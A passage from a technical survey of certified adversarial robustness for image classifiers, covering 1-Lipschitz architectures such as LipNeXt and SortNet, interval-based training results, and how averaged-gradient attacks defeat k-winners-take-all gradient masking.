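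This argument does not cover networks in which every matrix is orthogonal or has singular values of at most 1, the kind designers usually train. Running two networks side by side stacks their first matrices, which can produce a singular value above 1. For example, stacking the 1×1 matrix (1) on itself gives a column of length √2, so its singular value is √2. Anil and colleagues left this case open, although they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice.

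The restriction to one output also matters for classifiers. If each class score is separately 1-Lipschitz, the difference between two scores can have Lipschitz constant 2, so a margin m certifies only a radius of m/2. The radius of 0.707m requires the whole score vector to be 1-Lipschitz. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows whether these networks can approximate every such vector function.

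Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, later proved that under the same weight conditions MaxMin networks can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly. For d inputs between 0 and 1, a network with depth of order d² · log₂(2√d/ε) and a total of order (2√d/ε)^(d²) units can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function to within ε. For two inputs and an error of 0.1, the expression for the number of units equals 640,000. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, its exponent is above nine million, so the bound is too large to be a practical guide to network size. With groups of about 2√d/ε entries, the depth bound no longer depends on ε.

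Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) show in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* that a network with full sorting needs only three layers to represent any continuous piecewise linear function. Every such function is a minimum of maximums of linear functions. The first layer computes the linear functions, grouped by maximum, and adds a different large constant to each group so that one sort of the whole layer finds the maximum in every group. The second layer removes the constants and sorts again to find the smallest maximum, which the third layer outputs. A two-layer network sorts only once, and in the paper's experiments it failed to fit a simple roof-shaped function.

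Cohen and colleagues prove their result for ℓ∞ and leave ℓ2 open. For a single output, the same construction also works in ℓ2 if the rows of the first matrix have Euclidean length at most 1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove the missing step in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showing that piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all other 1-Lipschitz functions in ℓ2.

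The main result of Murari and colleagues is that ReLU networks can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output if they have residual connections. Their layer is

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value. This layer is 1-Lipschitz, and one choice of weights turns it into MaxMin. With τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), it maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1)), which is the larger entry followed by the smaller. The input (1, 3), for instance, becomes (3, 1). The limitation of ReLU therefore applies to plain stacks of layers, where nothing restores the part that ReLU removes.

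Murari and colleagues give two versions of the theorem. The first allows any width and depth but does not separately limit the first linear layer, so training has to keep the whole network 1-Lipschitz by other means. The second limits every layer explicitly and needs a width of only d + 3, with extra linear layers between the residual ones. Neither covers the common practice of using residual layers alone and limiting the first linear layer to norm 1.

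### Replacing MaxMin with an absolute value

In ℓ2, MaxMin is an absolute value in rotated coordinates. For a pair (a, b), define

s = (a + b)/√2 and t = (a − b)/√2.

This change of coordinates is orthogonal. MaxMin leaves the sum of the pair unchanged, so s stays the same. The difference between the larger and the smaller entry is |a − b|, so t becomes |t|. Rotating back gives

max(a, b) = (s + |t|)/√2 and min(a, b) = (s − |t|)/√2.

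For (1, 3), s is 2.83 and t is −1.41. Changing t to 1.41 and rotating back gives (3, 1).

In a network with orthogonal weights, the weight matrices before and after the activation can absorb these rotations. Replacing MaxMin with an absolute value on half of the entries therefore does not change which functions the network can represent. The absolute value also preserves the gradient's length, since its slope is always 1 or −1. The theorem about ReLU does not apply to the absolute value because the absolute value decreases for negative inputs. The equivalence is specific to ℓ2, since the rotation has Lipschitz constant √2 in ℓ∞.

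Hu and colleagues call this activation β-Abs. It takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Unlike MaxMin, it does not compare pairs of entries, and β can be any fraction. They trained the same network with each of four activations on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% |
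| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% |

The first two rows are equivalent in theory but differ by 0.2 points, so the further 0.3-point gain in certified accuracy at β = 0.75 is weak evidence that this setting is better. The main reason to choose β-Abs is its simplicity.

### The architecture of LipNeXt

LipNeXt, the network that Hu and colleagues built with this activation, uses no convolutions. Each of its blocks has three steps.

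1. Add a learned number to all channels at each image position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R, shift some of them by one pixel, and multiply by Rᵀ. One sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and the remaining three quarters stay in place.
3. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix, add a bias and apply β-Abs with β = 0.75.

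Adding a constant does not change distances, and the shift wraps around at the edges, so it only rearranges values. The whole block is therefore 1-Lipschitz. The last block is followed by ℓ2-norm pooling over each channel's whole map, which also has Lipschitz constant 1.

The shifts replace convolutions within single channels. Hu and colleagues prove that such a convolution, with the same wraparound at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. It can then only shift the image and possibly change its sign. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%, because information can no longer move between positions. Shifting every channel gives 67.4%.

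LipNeXt's other innovation is how it trains its orthogonal matrices. Earlier networks usually computed these matrices from unconstrained parameters at every step, which adds computation. LipNeXt updates each matrix directly by multiplying it by exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A, so it stays orthogonal. Because the updates are small, the first few terms of the exponential series are usually enough. The shortest version, I + A + A²/2, slightly lengthens some vectors, and such errors accumulate, so Hu and colleagues reset all singular values to 1 at the end of every epoch.

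These errors affect the certificate as well as training. If each of 32 blocks had constant 1.001, the network's constant could be as high as 1.03, and the certified radii could be about 3% too large. Brau and colleagues warn that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the computation. Anyone who needs a strict guarantee should bound the singular values of the final weights in higher precision and allow for rounding in the forward pass.

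Designers who prefer convolutions can use the library described in *Orthogonium* (2025), which provides orthogonal and other 1-Lipschitz layers, with a slowdown of about 10% on ImageNet compared with ordinary convolutions.

### Certified accuracy compared with earlier networks

LiResNet and BRONet are earlier certified networks that use MaxMin. BRONet consists of 1-Lipschitz layers, whereas LiResNet estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block and adds a penalty to the loss to keep the product of these constants small. The table compares them with LipNeXt, all trained without generated images.

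| Data and network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
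| Tiny ImageNet, LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than a BRONet of similar size, by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. Making LipNeXt four times larger raises its certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowers it at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

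Generated training images reduce this problem and have a larger effect than the architecture. They raise the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255. With the same kind of extra data, the method behind BRONet reaches 78.3%, less than one point lower. Only the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt has a larger lead, with 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

The advantage on ImageNet also depends on the training data.

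| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest LipNeXt beats the better BRONet by only 0.5 points in certified accuracy and by 4.7 points in clean accuracy. It has about 23 times as many parameters but uses no generated images. The difference in accuracy is larger at an ℓ2 radius of 1, for which Hu and colleagues trained separate networks. At that radius, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images and has 41.0% clean accuracy, while LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, certifies 14.2% and has 18.8% clean accuracy.

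LipNeXt continues to improve with size. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. With parameters fixed at one billion, networks with 32 blocks did better than those with 8 or 128.

### The trade-off with clean accuracy

Some of the differences between networks come from the loss function. AOL, an earlier network, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255 without generated data, more than LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) explain in *LiST* how training sets the balance between certified robustness and clean accuracy. Rescaling the scores of a finished network leaves its certified radii unchanged, but during training the scale factor changes the loss. A small factor favours robustness because the loss keeps rewarding larger margins even on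 images the network already classifies correctly. If the factor is large, the loss on these images soon becomes negligible and training concentrates on the errors, which favours clean accuracy.

Chiron and colleagues choose the factor by calibration, matching the network's confidence to how often it is right. After each epoch they reduce the factor if the network is overconfident and increase it if underconfident. This gives a reproducible setting without a manual search, but an application that needs a particular radius may need a different balance. Comparing two architectures at one radius can therefore mislead if their losses favour different radii.

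Certified accuracy remains well below clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of clean images correctly, 11 points above its certified accuracy at 36/255 and 37 points above it at 108/255. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so the true gaps may be smaller. Brau and colleagues put the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for an adversarially trained network without a certificate. Those attacks can change every colour value by up to 8/255, so the result is not directly comparable with certified accuracy in ℓ2.

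On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 16 points lower. An ordinary ResNet-50, with roughly 25 million parameters, reaches about 76% clean accuracy, about 19 points more than LipNeXt. More than half of the gap between the ResNet-50's clean accuracy and LipNeXt's certified accuracy is therefore present on unperturbed images.

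## Building networks from order statistics for per-coordinate perturbations

In the ℓ∞ setting, an attacker may change every coordinate of the input by up to ε. For a 32×32 colour image and ε = 8/255, the perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 1.74, about 12 times the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A certificate for that usual ℓ2 radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level. A useful ℓ∞ certificate therefore needs layers that are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

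In the ℓ∞ norm, a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute weights in each row sum to at most 1. If the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, its prediction cannot change under any perturbation smaller than half its output margin. Zhang and colleagues prove that this margin can be very small if the activation acts on each entry separately, and that rank-based operations remove this limit on the margin.

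### Two limits on networks with element-wise activations

Both theorems concern what Zhang and colleagues call standard Lipschitz networks, which have linear layers with the row constraint above, biases, and any 1-Lipschitz activation applied to each entry separately.

The first theorem uses Boolean datasets, in which every input is a vector of d zeros and ones and the label is 0 or 1. Two different inputs are always at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible on any such dataset. For example, a classifier can reach this radius by scoring each class with the negative ℓ∞ distance from the input to the nearest data point in that class, because each score is 1-Lipschitz and the margin is 1 at every data point.

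- **Classification.** Take any non-constant rule that depends only on the number of ones, such as AND, OR, majority or parity. Some Boolean dataset labelled by this rule has the property that no standard network can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on all of its points.
- **Approximation.** For d ≥ 2 and any k, every standard network differs from the order statistic x_(k) by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some input with entries between 0 and 1.

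With 3,072 inputs, the largest possible radius is 0.00016 and the smallest possible error is 0.4998. A constant output of 1/2 has an error of 0.5, so the best standard network is hardly better.

The maximum of two inputs shows why. It equals 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

1. Take a unit in the first layer with weights w₁ and w₂. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes its output by at most |w₁|, and moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes it by at most |w₂|. The two changes add up to at most 1.
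2. A unit in the next layer combines such outputs with absolute weights that sum to at most 1. Its two changes therefore also add up to at most 1. The same holds in every later layer, whatever the width or depth.
3. At least one of the two moves changes the network's output by no more than 1/2. The maximum changes by 1, so the network's error is at least 1/4 at one end of that move.

The function 1/4 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 attains this error of 1/4, so the bound is exact.

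With d inputs there are d such moves, one per coordinate. Their changes still add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/d, and the error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. For the k-th largest entry, the proof uses pairs of points with k − 1 and k ones.

The same argument proves the classification theorem. A classifier has two scores, so on one of the moves the scores change by at most 2/d in total. If the two ends of that move have different labels and the network classifies both correctly, the margins at the two ends add up to at most 2/d. At least one margin is therefore at most 1/d, and the certified radius at that end is at most 1/(2d).

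The theorem limits the certified radius, but a network's true robust radius can be larger. A standard network can compute (x₁ + x₂)/2 and |x₁ − x₂|/2 in its first layer and average them in its second, which gives half the maximum. Thresholding this value at 1/4 computes OR correctly under every perturbation smaller than 1/2. But if the two scores are max(x₁, x₂)/2 − 1/4 and its negative, the margin at each data point is 1/2 and the certified radius is only 1/4, which equals the theorem's limit of 1/(2d). The certified radius is too small because the calculation assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1, when the true constant is 1/2. A tighter bound on the constant would certify the full radius of 1/2, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems may not apply to such bounds.

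The absolute value can replace MaxMin in ℓ2 but does not help in ℓ∞, because the proof applies to any 1-Lipschitz activation. Preserving the length of the gradient is therefore not sufficient in ℓ∞.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the theorem explains why standard Lipschitz networks do poorly on MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white. This is plausible but unproven, because a digit's class does not depend only on the number of white pixels.

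### Order statistics from ℓ∞-distance neurons

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaced the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

y = ‖x − w‖_∞ + b.

By the triangle inequality, this neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ for any w and b, so the weights can be trained without constraints. The design worked well before anyone had a good explanation, and Zhang and colleagues traced its success to the maximum inside the norm.

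For inputs between 0 and 1, each coordinate of w has three useful settings:

- w_i = −1 gives |x_i − w_i| = 1 + x_i, which rises with the input.
- w_i = 2 gives 2 − x_i, which falls with the input.
- w_i = 1/2 gives at most 1/2, so the neuron ignores x_i if any other coordinate has one of the first two settings.

With every w_i = −1 and b = −1, the neuron returns the maximum of its inputs, which no standard network can approximate well.

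Two layers can compute any order statistic. For example, the median of three numbers is the largest of the three pairwise minimums. The first layer has one neuron per pair, with w_i = 2 for the inputs in the pair and 1/2 for the remaining input. Each neuron outputs 2 minus the smaller input in its pair. For x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), the outputs are 1.8 for the first and second inputs, 1.4 for the first and third, and 1.8 for the second and third. A second-layer neuron with w = (2, 2, 2) and b = 0 then outputs the median, max(0.2, 0.6, 0.2) = 0.6.

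The same two layers can represent every Boolean function, because every Boolean function can be written as an OR of ANDs. But this can take a very large number of neurons. The construction needs 184,756 in the first layer to compute the tenth-largest of 20 inputs. Deeper networks can compute a median with far fewer neurons by sorting in stages.

### Why MaxMin networks must be deep

MaxMin also computes a maximum, but only of two values at a time. In the proof above, the changes at any unit added up to at most 1. A MaxMin unit can double this total, because its output may change with one input on some moves and with the other on the rest. An M-layer network has M − 1 MaxMin activations, so its total is at most 2^(M−1), while reproducing an order statistic of d inputs requires a total of at least d.

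A MaxMin network therefore needs more than log₂ d layers to approximate any order statistic closely. For 3,072 inputs, the minimum is 13 layers. With four layers, the error is at least 0.499 at some input, however wide the network is. A depth of order log d is also enough, because MaxMin can carry out the comparisons of a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of pairwise swaps.

Some Boolean functions need far more depth. Zhang and colleagues show that, on Boolean data, a MaxMin network can compute only functions that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each can compute. Such a circuit with M layers and one output has at most 2^(M+1) − 1 gates. Most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2^d/d gates, so M must grow in proportion to d.

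This is consistent with the earlier theorem that MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, because the theorem allows networks of any depth. In practice, deep MaxMin networks are hard to train under the ℓ∞ constraint, and earlier experiments used at most four layers.

### The SortNet neuron

SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives every neuron access to the full sorted list of its inputs. Each neuron computes

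y = w₁z_(1) + w₂z_(2) + … + w_d z_(d), where z = |x + b| and |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

Here b is a vector of shifts that belongs to this neuron alone, and the absolute value acts on each entry. None of the steps can increase an ℓ∞ distance:

1. Adding b moves both inputs equally.
2. The absolute value has constant 1.
3. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz, by the counting proof given earlier.
4. If no entry of the sorted list moves by more than ε, the weighted sum moves by at most (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)ε ≤ ε.

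A layer of such neurons is also 1-Lipschitz, because the ℓ∞ norm of its output change is the largest change in any one neuron.

With w = (1, 0, …, 0), the neuron is an ℓ∞-distance neuron. The general definition also allows activations other than the absolute value, and with the identity, SortNet can reproduce any GroupSort network. SortNet has an advantage over GroupSort because each neuron has its own shifts. A large shift moves an input to the top of one neuron's list without changing the order for other neurons, whereas all neurons in a GroupSort group share one ordering.

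### Training without sorting

Sorting thousands of values separately for every neuron would be too slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by fixing the weights to a geometric series,

w_i = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

Training then adjusts only the neuron's shifts b. With these weights, the output equals the expected maximum of z when each entry is independently kept with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise set to zero. This expectation is easy to estimate by sampling. The largest entry is the maximum if it is kept, which has probability 1 − ρ. The second-largest is the maximum if it is kept and the largest is not, which has probability ρ(1 − ρ). Continuing down the list gives the weights w_i.

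For example, let z = (0.3, 0.6, 0.4) and ρ = 0.5. The weighted sum of the sorted entries is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.4375. The sampled maximum is 0.6 with probability 1/2, 0.4 with probability 1/4, 0.3 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, so its average is also 0.4375.

Each training step uses one such sample, much like dropout, which switches off random units during training. Sampling also saves computation, because the network can skip any hidden neuron whose output the next layer will discard. The sample is an unbiased estimate for one neuron given its inputs, but not for a whole network, because the later layers are nonlinear.

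A maximum over 5,120 inputs passes the gradient to only one of them, which slows learning. Training therefore starts with the ℓp norm in place of the maximum and raises p from 8 to 1,000. The ℓp norm has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 5,120^(1/p), which is 2.9 for p = 8 and still 1.009 for p = 1,000. The last epochs use the exact maximum, whose constant is 1.

After training, the network computes the weighted sum without random sampling. The weights shrink so quickly that Zhang and colleagues keep only the ten largest entries, a top-k selection with k = 10. With ρ = 0.3, the omitted terms would add at most 0.0006% of the largest entry. The certificate remains valid without them because the neuron uses only sorted values and the remaining weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the selection Lipschitz.

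### Results in 2022

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used five or six fully connected SortNet layers. For the larger datasets and the CIFAR-10 result at radius 2/255, they put a small ordinary network on top of the SortNet layers and certified that part with interval bounds. The table compares SortNet's certified accuracy with that of ℓ∞-distance nets and the best networks trained on interval or linear bounds in the same comparison. ImageNet-64 is ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels.

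| Data and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet, clean | SortNet, certified | ℓ∞-distance net, certified | Interval or linear bounds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.0% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | 40.1% | 35.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.7% | 18.2% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
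| ImageNet-64, 1/255 | 14.8% | 9.5% | Not reported | 8.7% |

A shallow MaxMin network did much worse than networks built from order statistics, certifying 79.0% of MNIST images at radius 0.1 and only 2.0% at 0.3. This agrees with the depth theorem, although training difficulties could also contribute.

SortNet's lead over ℓ∞-distance nets is less certain. The SortNet figures are the best of eight training runs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the median run certified 40.08%, while the best ℓ∞-distance net, which had its own carefully tuned training procedure, certified 40.06%. When Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of network with the same procedure, raising ρ from 0 to about 0.3 often added more than five percentage points of certified accuracy. The lower order statistics therefore help, but better training of a maximum-only network can make up much of the difference.

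At a perturbation size of 8/255, SortNet kept 41.5% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, only 1.1 points above its certified accuracy. A better certification method could therefore add at most 1.1 points, and any larger gain has to come from a more robust network.

One method, COLT, had higher certified accuracy than SortNet at 2/255. COLT combines adversarial training with exact verification. It certified 60.5% of CIFAR-10 images, but certification took about 100,000 seconds, while SortNet took 8 seconds for the whole test set.

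An epoch of SortNet training on CIFAR-10 took about 14 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 19 for an ℓ∞-distance net, 70 for interval-based training and 252 for COLT. But SortNet trained for 3,000 epochs, or about 12 hours, so the time per epoch makes its training seem shorter than it was. On ImageNet-64, the smaller SortNet certified 9.0% of images and took 715 seconds per epoch, compared with 16,269 for the best earlier method. The larger SortNet trained for four days on two cards.

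### Generated training images

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained SortNet on 30% real and 70% generated images. The image generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. With a pool of ten million generated images, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from Zhang and colleagues' 40.39% to 41.78%, and clean accuracy stayed almost the same at 54.75%.

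The gain was much larger on CIFAR-100, which spreads the same number of training images over 100 classes. Certified accuracy there rose from 9.2% to 17.3%. The best SortNets with generated data did not use dropout. On real images alone, removing dropout lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.7% to 37.4%, so the generated images seem to prevent overfitting as dropout otherwise would.

Altstidl and colleagues did not try larger SortNets. The layers are mostly fully connected, so doubling their width quadruples the computation. Zhang and colleagues had already named convolutional SortNets as an open problem. The lack of convolutions may be one reason for the low accuracy on larger images.

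### Interval-based training since 2022

ReLU networks have since overtaken SortNet at small radii. This is consistent with the theorems, because the ReLU networks have no per-layer norm limit and a verifier certifies each image separately.

The improvement comes from mixing interval bounds, which overestimate the worst-case loss, with attacks, which underestimate it. Training on intervals alone costs clean accuracy, and training on attacks alone produces networks that verifiers can rarely certify. CC-IBP, one of the mixed methods, takes the lead of the correct class over each other class and trains on

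(1 − α) · (lead under attack) + α · (lower bound on the lead from intervals).

Suppose the lead is 2 under attack and its interval bound is −6. With α = 0.01 the mixture is 1.92, so the loss is small and the loose bound has little effect. With α = 0.5 the mixture is −2, so training has to tighten the intervals. After training, a branch-and-bound verifier tries to certify each image.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) added a second network as a teacher. The teacher has the same architecture as the student but is trained only adversarially, and an extra loss term pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher had 78.2% clean accuracy and 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the 500 images tested. The student had 55.1% clean accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy.

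The next table gives De Palma's comparison of this method, CC-Dist, with SortNet and with training on intervals alone. The first number is clean accuracy and the second is certified accuracy.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Intervals alone | SortNet | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.1% / 56.2% | 67.7% / 56.9% | 81.6% / 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9% / 35.0% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
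| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 25.7% / 18.2% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| ImageNet-64, 1/255 | 16.0% / 6.1% | 14.8% / 9.5% | 28.2% / 14.0% |

At the small radii, CC-Dist's certified accuracy is 4 to 10 points higher than SortNet's, and its clean accuracy is much higher. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 comes from the mixed loss. Over six runs, the teacher raised certified accuracy there only from 63.5% to 64.4%.

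Part of SortNet's lead in 2022 also came from weak baselines. Later researchers who trained with interval bounds alone reached 56.2% at 2/255 and 19.8% on Tiny ImageNet, where they beat SortNet.

At 8/255, SortNet still leads by almost five points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, though nobody has proved it. The values of α are consistent with this suspicion: 0.01 was enough at 2/255, but training at 8/255 needed 0.5 and so relied heavily on intervals. Adding a teacher to SortNet is an obvious next experiment, which De Palma leaves to future work.

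Differences of half a point in this table mean little. The SortNet results are the best of several runs, and De Palma tuned CC-Dist on the test images, as is common in this field.

Further gains for ReLU networks followed within months. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also use an adversarially trained teacher, but match its class probabilities instead of its hidden layer. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

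(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · (interval loss),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given attacked image, the first term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks. In a comparison with matched settings, certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher than when the student copied hidden features.

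Randomized smoothing is competitive only at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius. It certifies robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, so covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best results Zhang and colleagues list for it are 62.6% at 2/255 and 25.2% at 8/255. Its guarantees hold only with high probability.

On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, SortNet's accuracy is about 55% even on clean images, well below the best adversarially trained network's 74% accuracy under attack.

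For radii of 1/255 or 2/255, mixed interval-based training is the better choice if certification can be done in advance. De Palma estimates 30 hours to verify the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 and 14 days for ImageNet-64. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet has the higher certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison. SortNet also suits applications that need a certificate for every new input, because each certificate takes only a forward pass.

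## Attacking networks that contain discontinuous selection

Hard top-k selection can prevent PGD from finding adversarial examples that exist, a problem known as gradient masking. The best-studied case is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), an activation designed to have this effect. An adversarially trained k-WTA network had a reported accuracy of about 50% under attack on CIFAR-10, but a better attack reduced it to 0.16%.

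### The case for k-WTA

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced every ReLU in a network with an activation that leaves the k largest values across all channels and positions of a layer unchanged and sets the rest to zero. For a layer of N values, k is γN rounded down, where γ is the sparsity ratio. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 64 channels of 32×32 values keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 values.

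When entry j displaces entry i, both have about the same value t, and the input to the next layer jumps by t(W_j − W_i), where W_i is the column of weights that multiplies entry i. A smaller γ raises the cutoff t and makes the jumps larger. But accuracy fell sharply, both with and without an attack, when γ was below about 0.1.

Attackers had beaten earlier gradient-masking defences by using a smooth approximation in place of the masking component. Xiao and colleagues knew of no such approximation for k-WTA, and added that an attacker would need one in every layer, so the approximation errors would accumulate. They also supported their design with two theorems.

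The first theorem concerns jumps in input space. It covers one layer with m inputs, l units, random Gaussian weights and zero biases. Multiplying an input x by a positive number does not change which units win, so the theorem measures only the perpendicular part d of the change from x to x′. If l is at least of order

(m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ)),

then with high probability every x′ with d²/‖x‖² ≥ β has a different set of winners from x. In a wide enough layer, even a small step therefore crosses a jump.

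The theorem requires a layer far wider than those in real networks. For a CIFAR-10 image in which every value is 0.5, a perturbation of 8/255 gives a β of at most about 0.004. With γ = 0.1 and the unspecified constant ignored, the required width is about 120 million units, while the widest layer of a ResNet-18 has 65,536 values. Later measurements confirmed that real k-WTA networks still jump at very small distances, but the theorem does not establish this for them.

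The second theorem explains why training still works. If no training input is a positive multiple of another and the layer is wide enough, then with high probability no two inputs share a winner, so training can fit each input almost independently. With γ = 0.1, at most ten inputs can have separate sets of winners, because each set takes up a tenth of the layer. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the sets overlap in practice.

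They also argue that, even without full separation, individual jumps hardly affect the training loss, because a small weight update changes the winners for only a few training inputs and the loss sums over all of them. Their plots of the training loss were largely smooth.

The next table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031, or about 8/255. "Under attack" is the lowest accuracy that any of five attacks produced. TRADES is the form of adversarial training mentioned earlier.

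| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 76.6% | 55.0% |

k-WTA appeared to add five to thirteen points of robustness at little cost. Xiao and colleagues also looked for a common symptom of gradient masking, namely that attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it. They did not find it. Adversarial examples made for a separate VGG19 network left the ordinary k-WTA network with 62.6% accuracy, far above the 13.1% under gradient attacks.

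### How an averaged gradient defeats k-WTA

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested the two γ = 0.1 networks. They report the original claims for these networks as 13.1% and 50.0%. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

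They then plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest along a random direction, changing the input by at most 0.1%. The curve stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, and stayed roughly constant again. A gradient describes the slope of only one plateau. The jumps can create adversarial examples where a smooth network would have been confidently correct.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can mislead an attacker. Suppose the loss has slope −20 on every plateau and jumps up by 1 at intervals of 0.01. Each plateau lowers the loss by 0.2 and each jump raises it by 1, so over longer distances the loss rises with slope +80. The gradient is −20 wherever it exists, so an attacker who follows it to raise the loss will move in the wrong direction. Comparing the losses 0.03 to either side of a point gives the correct slope, 4.8/0.06 = 80.

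The successful attack applies this idea in all directions at once. It uses the average loss over Gaussian noise around the input, which is smooth even if the loss itself has jumps. With n random perturbations δ_j of standard deviation σ, each used with both signs, the estimated gradient of this average is

g = (1/(2nσ²)) · Σ δ_j · [L(x + δ_j) − L(x − δ_j)].

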